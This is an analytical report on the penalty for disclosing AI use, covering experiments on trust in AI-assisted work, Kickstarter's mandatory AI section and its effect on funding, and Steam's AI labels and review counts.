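Behavior is a stronger test than trust ratings, because giving someone a low rating has no consequences for the rater. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), published before ChatGPT existed, reported an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company were randomly assigned to receive a tightly scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient human workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start of the call, the purchase rate fell by almost 80 percent. For every 100 sales by an undisclosed chatbot, a disclosed one would make about 20 and an inexperienced human about 25.

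Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The loss was smaller among customers with prior experience of AI. It was also smaller when the disclosure came later, which in INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) meant after the conversation or after the purchase. Disclosing later protects sales partly because customers then have little or no chance to act on what they learn.

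A later field test of AI callers found a much smaller loss. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied calls from a voice chatbot to 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a large Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11 percent. The journal's manuscript number dates from 2022, so the result is poor evidence that people have grown used to such callers. The purpose of the call probably matters more, since a driver who may get work from a call has more reason to stay on the line than someone hearing a sales pitch.

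In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with a charity's fundraising letters. Some were written by humans, some by AI, and some by one and edited by the other. All of them increased donations by similar amounts when readers weren't told about AI. The increase disappeared when the letter disclosed AI involvement, even if AI had only edited a human's text.

Workers who use AI face a similar problem with their colleagues. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which Dolan (2025) describes in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one, 1,215 participants read about employees who had received help from AI, from a human coworker or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than both other groups. The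 employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference. The ratings measure how people judge someone they know used AI, regardless of who revealed it, so they don't isolate the effect of a voluntary admission.

Reif and colleagues also tested whether such opinions affect decisions. They had 801 people complete a visual task and report how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, knowing their own pay would depend on the chosen candidate's performance. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose daily users. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that people are less willing to help colleagues who work with AI.

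Employees seem to expect this penalty. Reif and colleagues asked 497 people to imagine doing a task with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using the AI tool expected managers and coworkers to think worse of them and were less inclined to tell anyone what they had used.

### Confessing early or getting caught

Hiding AI use is also risky, because trust fell furthest in Schilke and Reimann's experiments when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article for general readers, they concluded that being upfront may be the better policy. Whether disclosure is better depends on how likely exposure is and how much more trust people lose when they are exposed than when they disclose.

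Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, provide figures for the first of these. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four Instagram posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on topics such as strep throat and hearing loss. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had used AI to make the posts. Some participants saw a badge and a caption stating that AI had generated or edited each post, some saw a denial of AI involvement, and some saw no mention of AI. A fifth group also saw no label, but after the last post the researchers told them that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to disclose it.

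On seven-point scales, early disclosure lowered the posts' credibility and the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 points each. Late exposure lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by a further 0.50 points. Long and colleagues write in their discussion that early disclosure had no effect on the agency's credibility, but their regressions show this small, statistically significant loss. Early disclosure didn't clearly make the CDC seem more transparent than silence did.

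An agency that cared only about its reputation would thus lose 0.18 points by disclosing and about 0.68 if someone exposed it. Disclosure would be the better choice if the chance of exposure were above 0.18 / 0.68, or about 26 percent. In the logo market, with clients who infer nothing from silence, that threshold was two thirds. It is lower here because the extra penalty for exposure is almost three times the disclosure penalty, whereas in the logo market it was only half.

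The agency also wants people to believe its posts and learn from them, which makes concealment more tempting. Participants in the late-exposure group took in the posts before they heard about AI. Long and colleagues report that those who saw an AI label from the start did 17 percent worse on questions about the content. That figure seems to overstate the effect, because it matches their statistical estimate if read as a 17 percent reduction in the odds of a correct answer. Participants got about 79 percent of the questions right on average, so the label would have lowered scores by roughly three percentage points.

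Participants who saw no label didn't suspect AI, and explicitly denying AI use did no better than saying nothing. Long and colleagues acknowledge that saying nothing is the most effective short-term strategy if detection is not a concern, though it is ethically questionable. They measured reactions within a single session, so they can't show how long either loss would last.

### Whether the penalty is fading

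Schilke and Reimann expect people to lose less by disclosing AI use as it becomes routine. If audiences start to doubt users because AI use seems unusual, fewer people will question a user's commitment or sincerity once it seems normal. This is a prediction from their theory, and the evidence so far is mixed.

The closest thing to evidence of a trend comes from repeated tests by the same three researchers. In March 2023, Raj, Berg and Seamans reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on how people evaluated writing. By June 2024 they had run 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, and disclosure lowered evaluations of creative writing by 6.2 percent on average. They tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty, according to the University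 of Michigan business school's article *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. These results don't suggest that a large early penalty wore off, but the writing samples also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

Differences between people give conflicting hints. Managers who used AI preferred candidates who did, and customers with AI experience were less put off by a sales bot, which suggests that the penalty will shrink as more people use AI. But frequent users in the experiments of Schilke and Reimann were no more forgiving than others. Age points the same way. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who stated that they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who stated that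 they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment. The effect was stronger among younger participants, although younger people tend to use AI more. (Because the comparison was with doctors who ruled out AI, it may overstate the loss compared with saying nothing.)

In UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, researchers who studied AI-written news before ChatGPT say they think the penalty for disclosing AI use isn't weakening as AI spreads. Settling this would require repeating the same experiment over several years with comparable participants.

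Some recent studies find no penalty, or even a gain. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) gave 40 news readers articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The one-line disclosure left trust and subscriptions unchanged, while the detailed one lowered both. With so few readers, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss from the one-line version. The loss from detailed disclosure is a problem for publishers, because *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites focus groups that wanted more than a bare label when AI has done substantial work. The same review notes that disclosure helped in some advertising studies and hurt in others.

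Disclosure can help most clearly when the audience is already suspicious. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues with research paper abstracts. Readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text had come from instead of judging its quality. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy. Readers of the CDC's posts had no such suspicion, so disclosure could not help in the same way.

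Giving a reason for using AI may also reduce the penalty. James, in *Revealing AI use can hurt nonprofit results and relationships*, summarizes research by Zhao, Zhou and Chen (2026), in which donors reacted badly to a charity's use of AI unless the charity explained why it needed AI. The field experiment registered as *Justification for AI Use* (2025) applies a similar idea to customer service calls made by an AI voice system.

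### Information or prejudice

The penalty hurts the person who discloses whether or not it is justified, but whether disclosure helps the audience depends on the reason for the penalty. If AI-assisted logos tend to be less original, a designer's admission helps the client choose. But a client who dislikes anything made with AI may turn down a logo that would have served just as well. Suppose such a logo would be worth 90 dollars to a client who will pay only 60 after hearing about AI, and the designer won't accept less than 70. Disclosure then prevents a sale that would have benefited both.

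Researchers can measure the effect of an AI label by showing everyone the same content and changing only what they say about its source. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read advice written by ChatGPT and were told that either ChatGPT or another online worker had written it. Those who were told it came from ChatGPT rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it.

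This doesn't prove prejudice. Readers usually can't check a health post, so if AI makes more errors on average, it is sensible for them to trust an AI post less. The CDC's posts were sound, but participants couldn't know that, so a false AI label could mislead even a rational reader.

This defense is weaker for enjoyment, because readers who have just finished a story can tell whether they liked it without knowing who wrote it. Yet in experiments by Raj and colleagues, people enjoyed identical writing less if they believed AI was involved. Even this isn't necessarily a mistake, since some readers may value a story partly because another person wrote it, as some buyers value handmade pottery. Disclosure helps these readers by telling them something they care about and can't see in the work.

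Another test is to vary how much of the work AI did. If the audience is making a reasonable inference, the penalty should grow with AI's share, and several results fit this. Disclosure hurt essays and stories most when AI had generated new content. Readers in the study by Akpinar and colleagues found human abstracts edited by AI the clearest and those written entirely by AI the least trustworthy. Long and colleagues also describe work by Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that most people assume an AI label means complete automation. When they explained that AI had played only a limited role, the penalty disappeared.

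In other experiments the extent of AI's role made no difference. Long and colleagues found that the charity letters lost their whole advantage whether they were labeled "edited by AI" or "generated by AI". Perhaps a word or two on a label doesn't change what people assume about the process, but a full explanation does. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust even when the audience already knew about the AI use. This is harder to explain, because the audience learned nothing new from the admission about how the work was made.

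The penalty also depends on the task. In the last experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,006 people judged candidates for jobs such as writing notes by hand or sending personalized emails. AI users seemed a worse fit for the manual work, but slightly better than others for digital work that suited AI. These participants seem to have considered what the tool is good for. In the hiring experiment, however, managers who used AI and managers who didn't tended to prefer opposite kinds of candidates for the same task. Both groups couldn't have been right about who would perform better, so at least some managers were relying on their own habits instead of evidence.

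An independent measure of quality would help show whether the audience is mistaken. Luo and colleagues used sales as one. They found that undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers, and concluded that customers were reacting to a subjective perception and not to any lack of competence. But sales measure only competence at selling. A customer who buys a financial product from a persuasive caller isn't necessarily better off than one who hangs up, so the drop in sales doesn't show that disclosure harmed customers.

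The health posts are better evidence of harm to an audience, because people who saw an AI label learned less from accurate information. Participants who saw an equivalent label denying AI use learned as much as those who saw no label, so the loss didn't come from the distraction of a label.

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, from the University of Kent, describes six studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues with nearly 4,000 people in the UK. Participants judged people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code to apologies and wedding vows. They were harshest about personal messages, even when the sender had been honest about using AI. Someone who receives an apology wants to know whether the sender gave it any thought, which the words alone can't show. Researchers who compared identical texts with and without an AI label would attribute the whole loss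 to the label, even though the recipient has learned something true about the sender.

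## Kickstarter: a compulsory AI section on project pages

Kickstarter is a crowdfunding site where creators ask the public for money to make things such as board games, comics and gadgets. Creators set a funding goal and get nothing if pledges fall short of it. Backers usually receive the finished product, but they decide whether to pledge before it exists, largely from what the creator has written. Disclosing AI use can therefore directly affect how much a project raises. Kickstarter made this disclosure compulsory on August 29, 2023, which lets researchers compare funding before and after.

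### What creators must disclose

Kickstarter's *Introducing Our AI Policy* (2023) set out the original rule. Creators submitting a project had to say whether they used AI to generate anything, whether their main aim was to develop generative AI, and whether they used AI in some other way. Those with AI-generated material had to explain which parts would be wholly original and which would come from AI, and say whether the owners of the works used to produce the AI parts had consented. Anyone building an AI tool had to disclose its data sources and how those sources handled consent and credit.

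Kickstarter's moderators then reviewed the project. If they accepted it, the creator's explanation appeared on the project page under the heading "Use of AI". Kickstarter said it might suspend projects that didn't disclose AI use properly, and would restrict creators from submitting other projects if they deliberately misrepresented one. Projects submitted before August 29 were exempt.

As of November 2026, Kickstarter's *Can I use AI-generated content in my project?* lists two simpler questions: whether the campaign page contains generative AI, and whether the final project will. Creators who answer yes must explain how they used it, and the explanation appears on the page with a fixed statement such as "I plan to use generative AI content in my project".

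Kickstarter's rules of May 12, 2026, reprinted in Graphic Policy's *Kickstarter Attacks Adult Comics While Updating its Rules* (2026), prohibit "excessive" AI use, which means projects with little or no human thought or involvement. Kickstarter can decline or suspend such a project even if its creator disclosed everything. A creator who let AI do most of the work therefore risks more by answering truthfully than one who used it for a few illustrations.

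In February 2024 Kickstarter ended a campaign after objecting to its AI disclosure. Coast Runner, a Texas company, was raising money for a desktop machine that cuts metal parts, and backers pledged more than $500,000 within hours. According to Coast Runner's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2024), Kickstarter told the company that it had failed to disclose an AI component, and removed the campaign two days later. Coast Runner says that it didn't use AI to develop the machine and that the machine works without AI. It had planned to offer some backers a license for another firm's AI tool that could write code for the machine, and says a Kickstarter employee had known this for months. It alleges that Kickstarter really acted under pressure from opponents of the Coast Runner founders' gun-related business. The 3D-printing site All3DP reported that it was unclear how the campaign had broken the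 AI rule, and quoted Coast Runner as saying that Kickstarter also objected to the resale of a third-party product (*Coast Runner Kickstarter Campaign Terminated, Relaunches on IndieGoGo*). Since most of the details come from one side of a lawsuit, the case is weak evidence of how Kickstarter generally handles concealment.

Another difficulty is that creators answer the questions before they have done most of the work. *Years-late RPG adventure project embraces AI, is forced to refund angry backers* (Carter, 2026) describes a set of role-playing adventures that raised $15,228 and was due in September 2024. Two years after that date, the publisher announced it would use generative AI to produce a reworked version for a different game system, and refused refunds. After three days of protest, it offered refunds to all backers who asked. Carter concluded that the publisher could do this without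 breaking Kickstarter's AI policy, although the spirit of the policy called for a clear explanation on the project's front page. AI wasn't the backers' only grievance, since they had also lost the game they paid for.

### Funding before and after the rule

*How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) is the most detailed study of the rule's effect. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group's results with the change in another's over the same period, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. The sample was 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024.

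Wang and Liang compiled 132 keywords to find AI projects from before the rule, when creators didn't have to disclose AI use: 75 technical terms such as "neural network", 27 expressions taken from campaigns, and 30 names of generative AI models such as ChatGPT. They counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one keyword, and about 15 percent of projects met this test. The keywords matched 1,185 of the 1,220 projects that disclosed AI use after the rule.

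Their main equation is:

log(funds raised) = α + β₁ × AI + β₂ × After + β₃ × (AI × After) + controls

AI equals 1 for an AI-related project and 0 for any other, and After equals 1 for a project that ended after the rule began. The controls include the project's category, its funding goal and its creator's past successes. The coefficient β₃ measures how much AI-related projects lost relative to the rest. Its estimate is −0.507. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this means that AI-related projects raised 39.8 percent less than they otherwise would have (1 − exp(−0.507)).

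The number of backers fell by 23.9 percent, which implies that those who remained each gave about a fifth less. The chance of reaching the funding goal fell by 5.7 percentage points. Before the rule, AI-related projects raised about 25 percent more than comparable projects, and afterwards they raised about 25 percent less.

Many of these AI-related projects disclosed nothing. If they were as common after the rule as in the whole sample, about 3,060 of the 20,514 later projects were AI-related, and fewer than four in ten of those had an AI section. Some of the others may have concealed their AI use, but a comic about a neural network would also have counted as AI-related even if a human drew every panel. The 39.8 percent is therefore an average over projects that disclosed AI use and projects that only mentioned AI.

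In a second analysis, Wang and Liang compared projects that disclosed AI use, along with similar projects from before the rule, to matched projects that disclosed none. Across these 4,880 projects, the coefficients imply that disclosure reduced funds raised by about 63 percent and the number of backers by about 47 percent. These estimates are closer than those from the first analysis to the penalty for a creator who fills in the AI section.

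### How the wording changes the loss

Wang and Liang also examined what creators wrote in that section. A language model judged how much of the work AI had done, how explicit the explanation was, and how authentic it seemed, meaning personal and honest rather than generic. Separate software scored how upbeat the explanation was. Wang and Liang then tested the same four features in online experiments with 318 Americans, who read a project description with an AI disclosure and rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale. The disclosures came from real Kickstarter pages, and ChatGPT rewrote each one to reverse the feature under study.

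| Feature of the disclosure | Funds raised on Kickstarter, compared with disclosures without the feature | Willingness to pledge without the feature | Willingness to pledge with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive AI involvement | 55% less | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Explicit explanation | About twice as much | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Authentic wording | About twice as much | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Very upbeat tone | 40% less | 4.6 | 3.2 |

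Extensive AI use seems to hurt mainly by making the creator look less competent. In the experiment, it cut the creator's competence ratings from 5.8 to 2.6. The upbeat tone made participants suspect that the creator was exaggerating what AI contributed, which Wang and Liang call AI washing. Ratings of this suspicion rose from 2.3 to 5.5, and participants who suspected AI washing also thought the creator less competent. Explicit and authentic wording reduced the suspicion. As in Schilke and Reimann's dismissal experiment, the ratings can't establish that one perception led to the other.

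The experiments are probably a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. Wang and Liang excluded 52 people who didn't notice the intended feature, which may have widened the gaps between groups, although they report very similar results with everyone included. No participant risked any money. Every participant saw some disclosure, so the results can help a creator choose between two ways of disclosing AI use, but can't show whether any wording would do as well as not disclosing it.

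Creators who explain their AI use carefully may also prepare better campaigns. Wang and Liang's results barely changed when they controlled for how explicit, authentic and upbeat the rest of the project description was, but this doesn't rule out other differences, such as a better product. Any creator can choose clear and restrained wording, but wording doesn't change how much AI a project uses, so the best-funded disclosures come partly from creators who used less of it.

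### Other studies of the same rule

Other studies with different methods also find a penalty. Bai, Yao and Xu (2026), in *The Transparency Penalty Unraveled*, analyzed 41,073 Kickstarter projects, reweighting them so that those with and without a disclosure were comparable on average. Projects that disclosed AI use raised significantly less. Singhal, Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Will Your AI Turn Backers Away?*, found in more than 63,000 projects launched from 2022 to 2024 that disclosure made a campaign less likely to succeed, mostly because fewer people backed it and not because creators had set different goals.

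OwnYourAI's *Market Responses to AI Statements in Creative Domains*, a consulting firm's summary of someone else's research on 42,745 campaigns, reports that projects disclosing AI use had 33 percent fewer backers than projects that didn't mention AI, and that the gap was smaller when creators described AI as assisting human work. Projects that took a stand against AI had 29 percent more backers than those that didn't mention it. If that is right, backers don't treat silence about AI as a promise of human work.

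These studies cover Kickstarter in overlapping periods and must share many of the same projects, so they do not independently confirm one another's findings. Each is more useful for what it adds about where the penalty is largest.

Bai and colleagues found a smaller penalty for AI-generated pictures than for AI-generated text. The difference was wider when the AI material was part of the final product than when it was only in the marketing. Perhaps backers see text as the substance of a book or game and pictures as decoration, but that wouldn't apply to an art book. The finding may also partly reflect differences between the kinds of projects that use AI for pictures and those that use it for text.

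Singhal and colleagues found a larger penalty for technology projects, though one might expect people who back gadgets to be fairly comfortable with AI. They suggest that these backers particularly value authenticity and human ingenuity. Another possible explanation is AI washing. Gadget makers often present AI as a selling point, so backers have more reason to suspect exaggeration than when a novelist admits to using AI for a cover.

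Singhal and colleagues also found a smaller penalty when the campaign description was easy to read and more subjective. The readability result fits the advantage Wang and Liang found for explicit disclosures, although Wang and Liang looked at the AI section rather than the description of the whole campaign.

### Whether disclosure caused the fall

Ideally, Wang and Liang would have followed the same AI users as disclosure changed from voluntary to compulsory, but nobody recorded who used AI before the rule. Their keywords find only creators who mentioned AI, and before August 2023 most of them did so by choice, presumably because they expected it to attract backers.

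Suppose someone used an image generator for a card game in 2022 and didn't mention it. Wang and Liang's method would put that game in the comparison group. A similar creator in 2024, knowing the page would carry an AI section anyway, might also mention the generator in the description, and the project would then count as AI-related. If this happened often, the AI group gained creators who had never wanted to advertise AI, and its average funding could fall even if no backer changed their mind. Matching on recorded traits reduces this problem but can't identify the creators who used AI in 2022 without saying so.

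The comparison group also includes creators who concealed AI use after the rule. Wang and Liang argue that any such concealment makes their estimate of the penalty too low. That is plausible if the creators with the most to lose hide their AI use, because those who disclose it then have backers who mind AI less. But if creators with the most polished work find it easiest to hide AI use, they raise the comparison group's average, and the penalty looks larger than it is.

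The estimate would also be too high if backers moved their money from AI projects to other projects, but not by much, because only 15 percent of projects are AI-related. If each AI project lost $1,000 to the others, each of the others would gain about $176, so the estimated loss would be about $1,176.

Public opinion is harder to rule out, because people were arguing about generative AI throughout the period. In December 2022, Kickstarter's *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software* acknowledged that many creators were worried about AI art. Wang and Liang checked the months before the rule and found no significant change in the gap between AI-related and other projects. Those months include the release of ChatGPT and the arguments that followed, so a general turn against AI would probably have shown up by then. But opinion could still have turned later, and easier tools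 may have brought many weak AI projects to the site after 2023. Repeating the comparison on a crowdfunding site without an AI rule would help separate these explanations.

Under the rule, moderators also began to review AI projects, and Kickstarter warned that it was unlikely to accept AI tools whose data sources had no process for managing consent. These changes may have altered which AI projects reached backers. Disclosure is still the most likely main cause, because there was a sharp fall right after the rule and no decline before it. But 39.8 percent is better read as the effect of the whole policy and its timing than as the exact effect of disclosure.

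### Who pays, and who hides

Creators who truthfully disclose using AI bear most of the cost. Kickstarter takes a percentage of what projects raise, so it loses money too, unless backers fund other Kickstarter projects instead. Backers who care about AI gain information, and creators who use no AI may gain some of the money that others lose.

Wang and Liang's estimates also suggest how tempting concealment is. Suppose a project would raise $10,000 if its creator concealed AI use and about $6,000 if the creator disclosed it. If Kickstarter suspends every concealer it catches and they lose the whole sum, concealment raises more money on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below 40 percent. With the larger loss from the matched sample, that threshold rises to 63 percent. The threat of being barred from future campaigns lowers both thresholds for creators who plan to return, but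 matters little to someone with a single project.

We don't know how many creators take that gamble. Only 5.9 percent of the projects that ended after the rule disclosed AI use. If 8 percent of all projects used AI, about a quarter of those concealed it, and if 20 percent did, about seven in ten concealed it. Funding records can't distinguish between these cases.

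## Steam: compulsory AI labels on video games

Buyers on Steam, the main online store for PC games, can examine a finished game's art, voices and text for signs of AI, whereas Kickstarter backers pay before they can inspect the product. Valve, the US company that owns Steam, has required studios to disclose AI use since January 2024. Archived store pages show when each game acquired its label, which helps identify some of the studios that didn't disclose their AI use at first.

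### What studios must disclose

Valve introduced the rule when it opened Steam to what it called "the vast majority of games that use [AI]", as quoted by the trade site Game Developer.

Studios must complete a questionnaire about a game before Valve reviews it. Valve's *Content Survey*, the guide to this questionnaire, distinguishes AI content made during development from AI content generated during play. The original wording covered art, code and sound. Studios whose games generate content during play must also explain how they prevent illegal material. Much of the studio's answer appears on the game's store page, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024).

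In January 2026 Valve narrowed the rule, as McGlynn (2026) reported in *Valve softens Steam AI disclosure*. The new form, quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, says that efficiency gains from AI tools are "not the focus of this section". Studios must instead disclose AI content that ships with the game and reaches players, such as artwork, sound, story and translation. Marketing materials and the store page also count, according to 80 Level's *Steam has clarified its rules on the use of AI*, but AI coding tools don't. A studio that uses an image generator to brainstorm monsters therefore doesn't have to disclose this if none of the pictures reach players. The uses Valve exempted are mostly ones that neither it nor players could have seen.

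Valve's staff compare the answers with the game and its store page before release. Testers can see violence or nudity, but they often can't tell how an artist made a picture. According to the guide, Valve evaluates AI output as it does all other content, by checking that it is legal, infringes no rights and matches the marketing. Customers can report games after release, and studios must contact Steam's support staff to change their answers. The guide sets no specific penalty for a false answer about AI, but *New rules for AI-generated games on the STEAM platform*, from the Swedish patent office (PRV), warns that studios that break the rules risk removal from the store or legal action.

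Valve's reviewers are also short of time. Steam released a record 5,253 games in November 2026, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). Valve acknowledged "significant delays" in reviewing games and canceled a game demo festival planned for February.

### More AI or more honesty

By July 2025, about 20 percent of the games released on Steam that year disclosed AI use, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025). By mid-2026, about a third of new releases did, according to *Three years of AI on Steam*. For that census, the pseudonymous blogger fragwyz checked the store pages of 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026.

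The share has since risen further. *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* (McFerran, 2026) describes a Reddit user's count of more than 63,000 games, in which 1.7 percent of games released in January 2024 carried a disclosure, compared with 49.9 percent of those released in October 2026. The share was 53 percent in November, according to Output Lag.

The share of games that disclose AI use can rise because more studios use AI, because more of those that use it disclose it, or both. Suppose 40 percent of games contain AI content and half of their studios disclose it, so 20 percent of all games carry a disclosure. That share would rise to 33 percent if AI use grew to 66 percent of games and half of their studios still disclosed it, or if AI use stayed at 40 percent and more than four in five of those studios disclosed it.

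Greater AI use probably explains a large part of the increase in labeled releases, though studios may also have become more honest. In the census, monthly releases with a label rose from about 13 before the rule to about 530, while those without one rose from about 1,030 to 1,320. If studios had only become more honest, the number of unlabeled releases would have fallen as labeled games replaced them.

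The November figures include 2,463 games without a label, almost twice the monthly number in the census. The two sources may not count exactly the same releases, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference, and traditional game-making can't have grown so much in a few months. Some studios are probably working faster with AI coding tools, which they no longer have to mention, and others may be hiding AI art. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a game was made without AI, even if every studio obeys the rule.

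### Fewer reviews for labeled games

Valve doesn't publish sales figures, so researchers estimate them from the number of customer reviews. fragwyz uses a common rule of thumb that each review represents about 30 sales. This estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude for a single game, but it is more useful for comparing large groups of games.

Burton's *AI in Games* (2025), a study for the market research firm Game Oracle, covered 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9 percent disclosed AI use. Burton counted the reviews each game received in its first month, when most sales happen. Labeled games averaged four reviews and the others seven, according to Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales*. After Burton controlled for publisher, the studio's experience and the type of game, labeled games had about 53 percent fewer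 reviews, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. This gap is similar in size to the losses on Kickstarter.

Established studios seem to lose the most. Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* quotes Game Oracle's estimate that good studios lose 40 to 60 percent of their sales when they use AI. Inexperienced studios lose little, because their games would have struggled anyway.

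These figures don't separate the penalty for disclosing AI use from the effect of AI on the game itself. Burton studied the effect of using AI and treated the label as evidence of use. If synthetic voices make a game worse, some people will avoid it after watching a trailer, whether or not they read the label. Hiding the AI use in a finished game wouldn't recover those sales.

Developers who use AI may also have smaller budgets, which Burton couldn't measure. Game Oracle argued that a hidden factor could explain the gap only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and cut reviews by 22 percent. That threshold seems too low, because a factor that cuts reviews by 22 percent can't produce a 53 percent gap by itself, even if it affects every game made with AI and no others.

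A larger difference in budgets could explain the whole gap. Suppose the label has no effect, and well-funded games get 100 reviews while poorly funded ones get 20. If 80 percent of labeled games and 30 percent of the others are poorly funded, labeled games will average 36 reviews and the others 76, a gap of 53 percent. Fivefold differences are ordinary on Steam, where the top 1 percent of games earn about 94 percent of the revenue by fragwyz's estimate. But such an uneven split is less likely among games with similar publishers and equally experienced studios, so budgets probably explain only part of the gap.

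Players' answers to a survey also suggest that the label is only part of the cause. Game Industry Library's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games* describes a mid-2026 survey of about 3,800 committed Steam users, in which 31 percent viewed AI disclosure negatively and 43 percent had no major issue with it. If everyone in the first group avoided labeled games and nobody else did, sales would fall by 31 percent, much less than 53 percent. Many players also don't read the label closely. WN Hub's *Only 8% of gamers are strictly against AI-generated content in Steam games*, which seems to cover the same survey, reports that 10.9 percent never read the AI section and 44.7 percent only glance at it. But players who do read it can warn others.

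Review counts could also misstate the loss if buyers of labeled games write reviews less often. If a labeled game had 47 reviews and each represented 40 sales instead of 30, it would have sold 1,880 copies. An unlabeled game with 100 reviews, at 30 sales each, would have sold 3,000, so the loss would be 37 percent.

In the census, which covers a longer period than Burton's analysis, labeled games reached 100 reviews at about 55 percent of the rate of unlabeled games released in the same month. This comparison adjusts only for time on sale, so differences between studios may explain more of the gap than in Burton's analysis. The ratio didn't rise over two years, even as AI tools got better and the label became common. If players were getting used to AI, labeled games should have started to catch up, unless their average quality was falling.

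### What the labels say and when they appear

Studios describe their AI use in their own words. fragwyz compared the labels of 138 successful games (at least 1,000 reviews) with those of 400 randomly chosen games that had fewer than 50 reviews after at least nine months on sale.

| Feature of the label | Successful games | Unsuccessful games |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 22 words | 13 words |
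| A single line of ten words or fewer | 13% | 35% |
| Wording that minimizes AI's role, such as "assist" | 59% | 41% |
| Assurance that humans checked the work | 21% | 12% |
| Mentions AI art, images or textures | 57% | 72% |
| Mentions AI voices | 24% | 8% |
| Mentions AI translation or other localization | 18% | 6% |

The wording is unlikely to be the main reason these games succeeded, because a studio that expects large sales has more to lose from a clumsy sentence and can pay someone to polish it. Some big publishers write only that generative AI "may have been used", which meets the requirement but gives buyers almost no information. Because the mandate lets studios choose their own words, they can still partly conceal their use of AI.

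Some studios also disclosed late. fragwyz used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to find when each label first appeared. Among labeled games with significant revenue, 22 percent added the label after release. *Crime Scene Cleaner*, for example, added its label 20 months after release. These late labels cluster around the January 2026 rewrite, which fragwyz interprets as a sweep to bring older games into compliance.

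It is odd that a narrower rule should prompt new disclosures. Perhaps the clearer form made studios realize that AI translation or marketing art counted, or perhaps Valve asked some of them to check. Others may have added AI content in an update, in which case they had hidden nothing at release. Most sales come soon after launch, so a studio that waits 20 months to disclose has already sold most of its copies without a label and loses far fewer sales than if it had disclosed early. The 22 percent also leaves out studios that have never disclosed their AI use.

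### Studios' views of the rule

Most people who work in the industry want disclosure. PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think* reported that 88.4 percent of respondents to a survey by the trade site GamesIndustry.biz thought Valve should force studios to declare any use of generative AI, and that almost half disagreed with the narrower rule. Wccftech's *New Survey Shows 9/10 Game Workers Disagree With Epic CEO Tim Sweeney* put the number of respondents at 826. Studios that don't use AI also stand to gain from a well-enforced rule.

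The best-known opponent is Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, which runs a rival store. In June 2026 he called the label a "Scarlet Letter of AI" and said it made success much harder for game makers (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). He had earlier argued that such labels make no sense in game stores because nearly all future games will involve AI (Vice, *Steam reviews have a serious AI problem that needs to be fixed*). If he is right about future games, buyers will eventually learn very little from a bare label, but a description of what AI did could still help them choose. The composer Joris de Man and the game maker Mike Bithell are among those who think players should be told (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games*).

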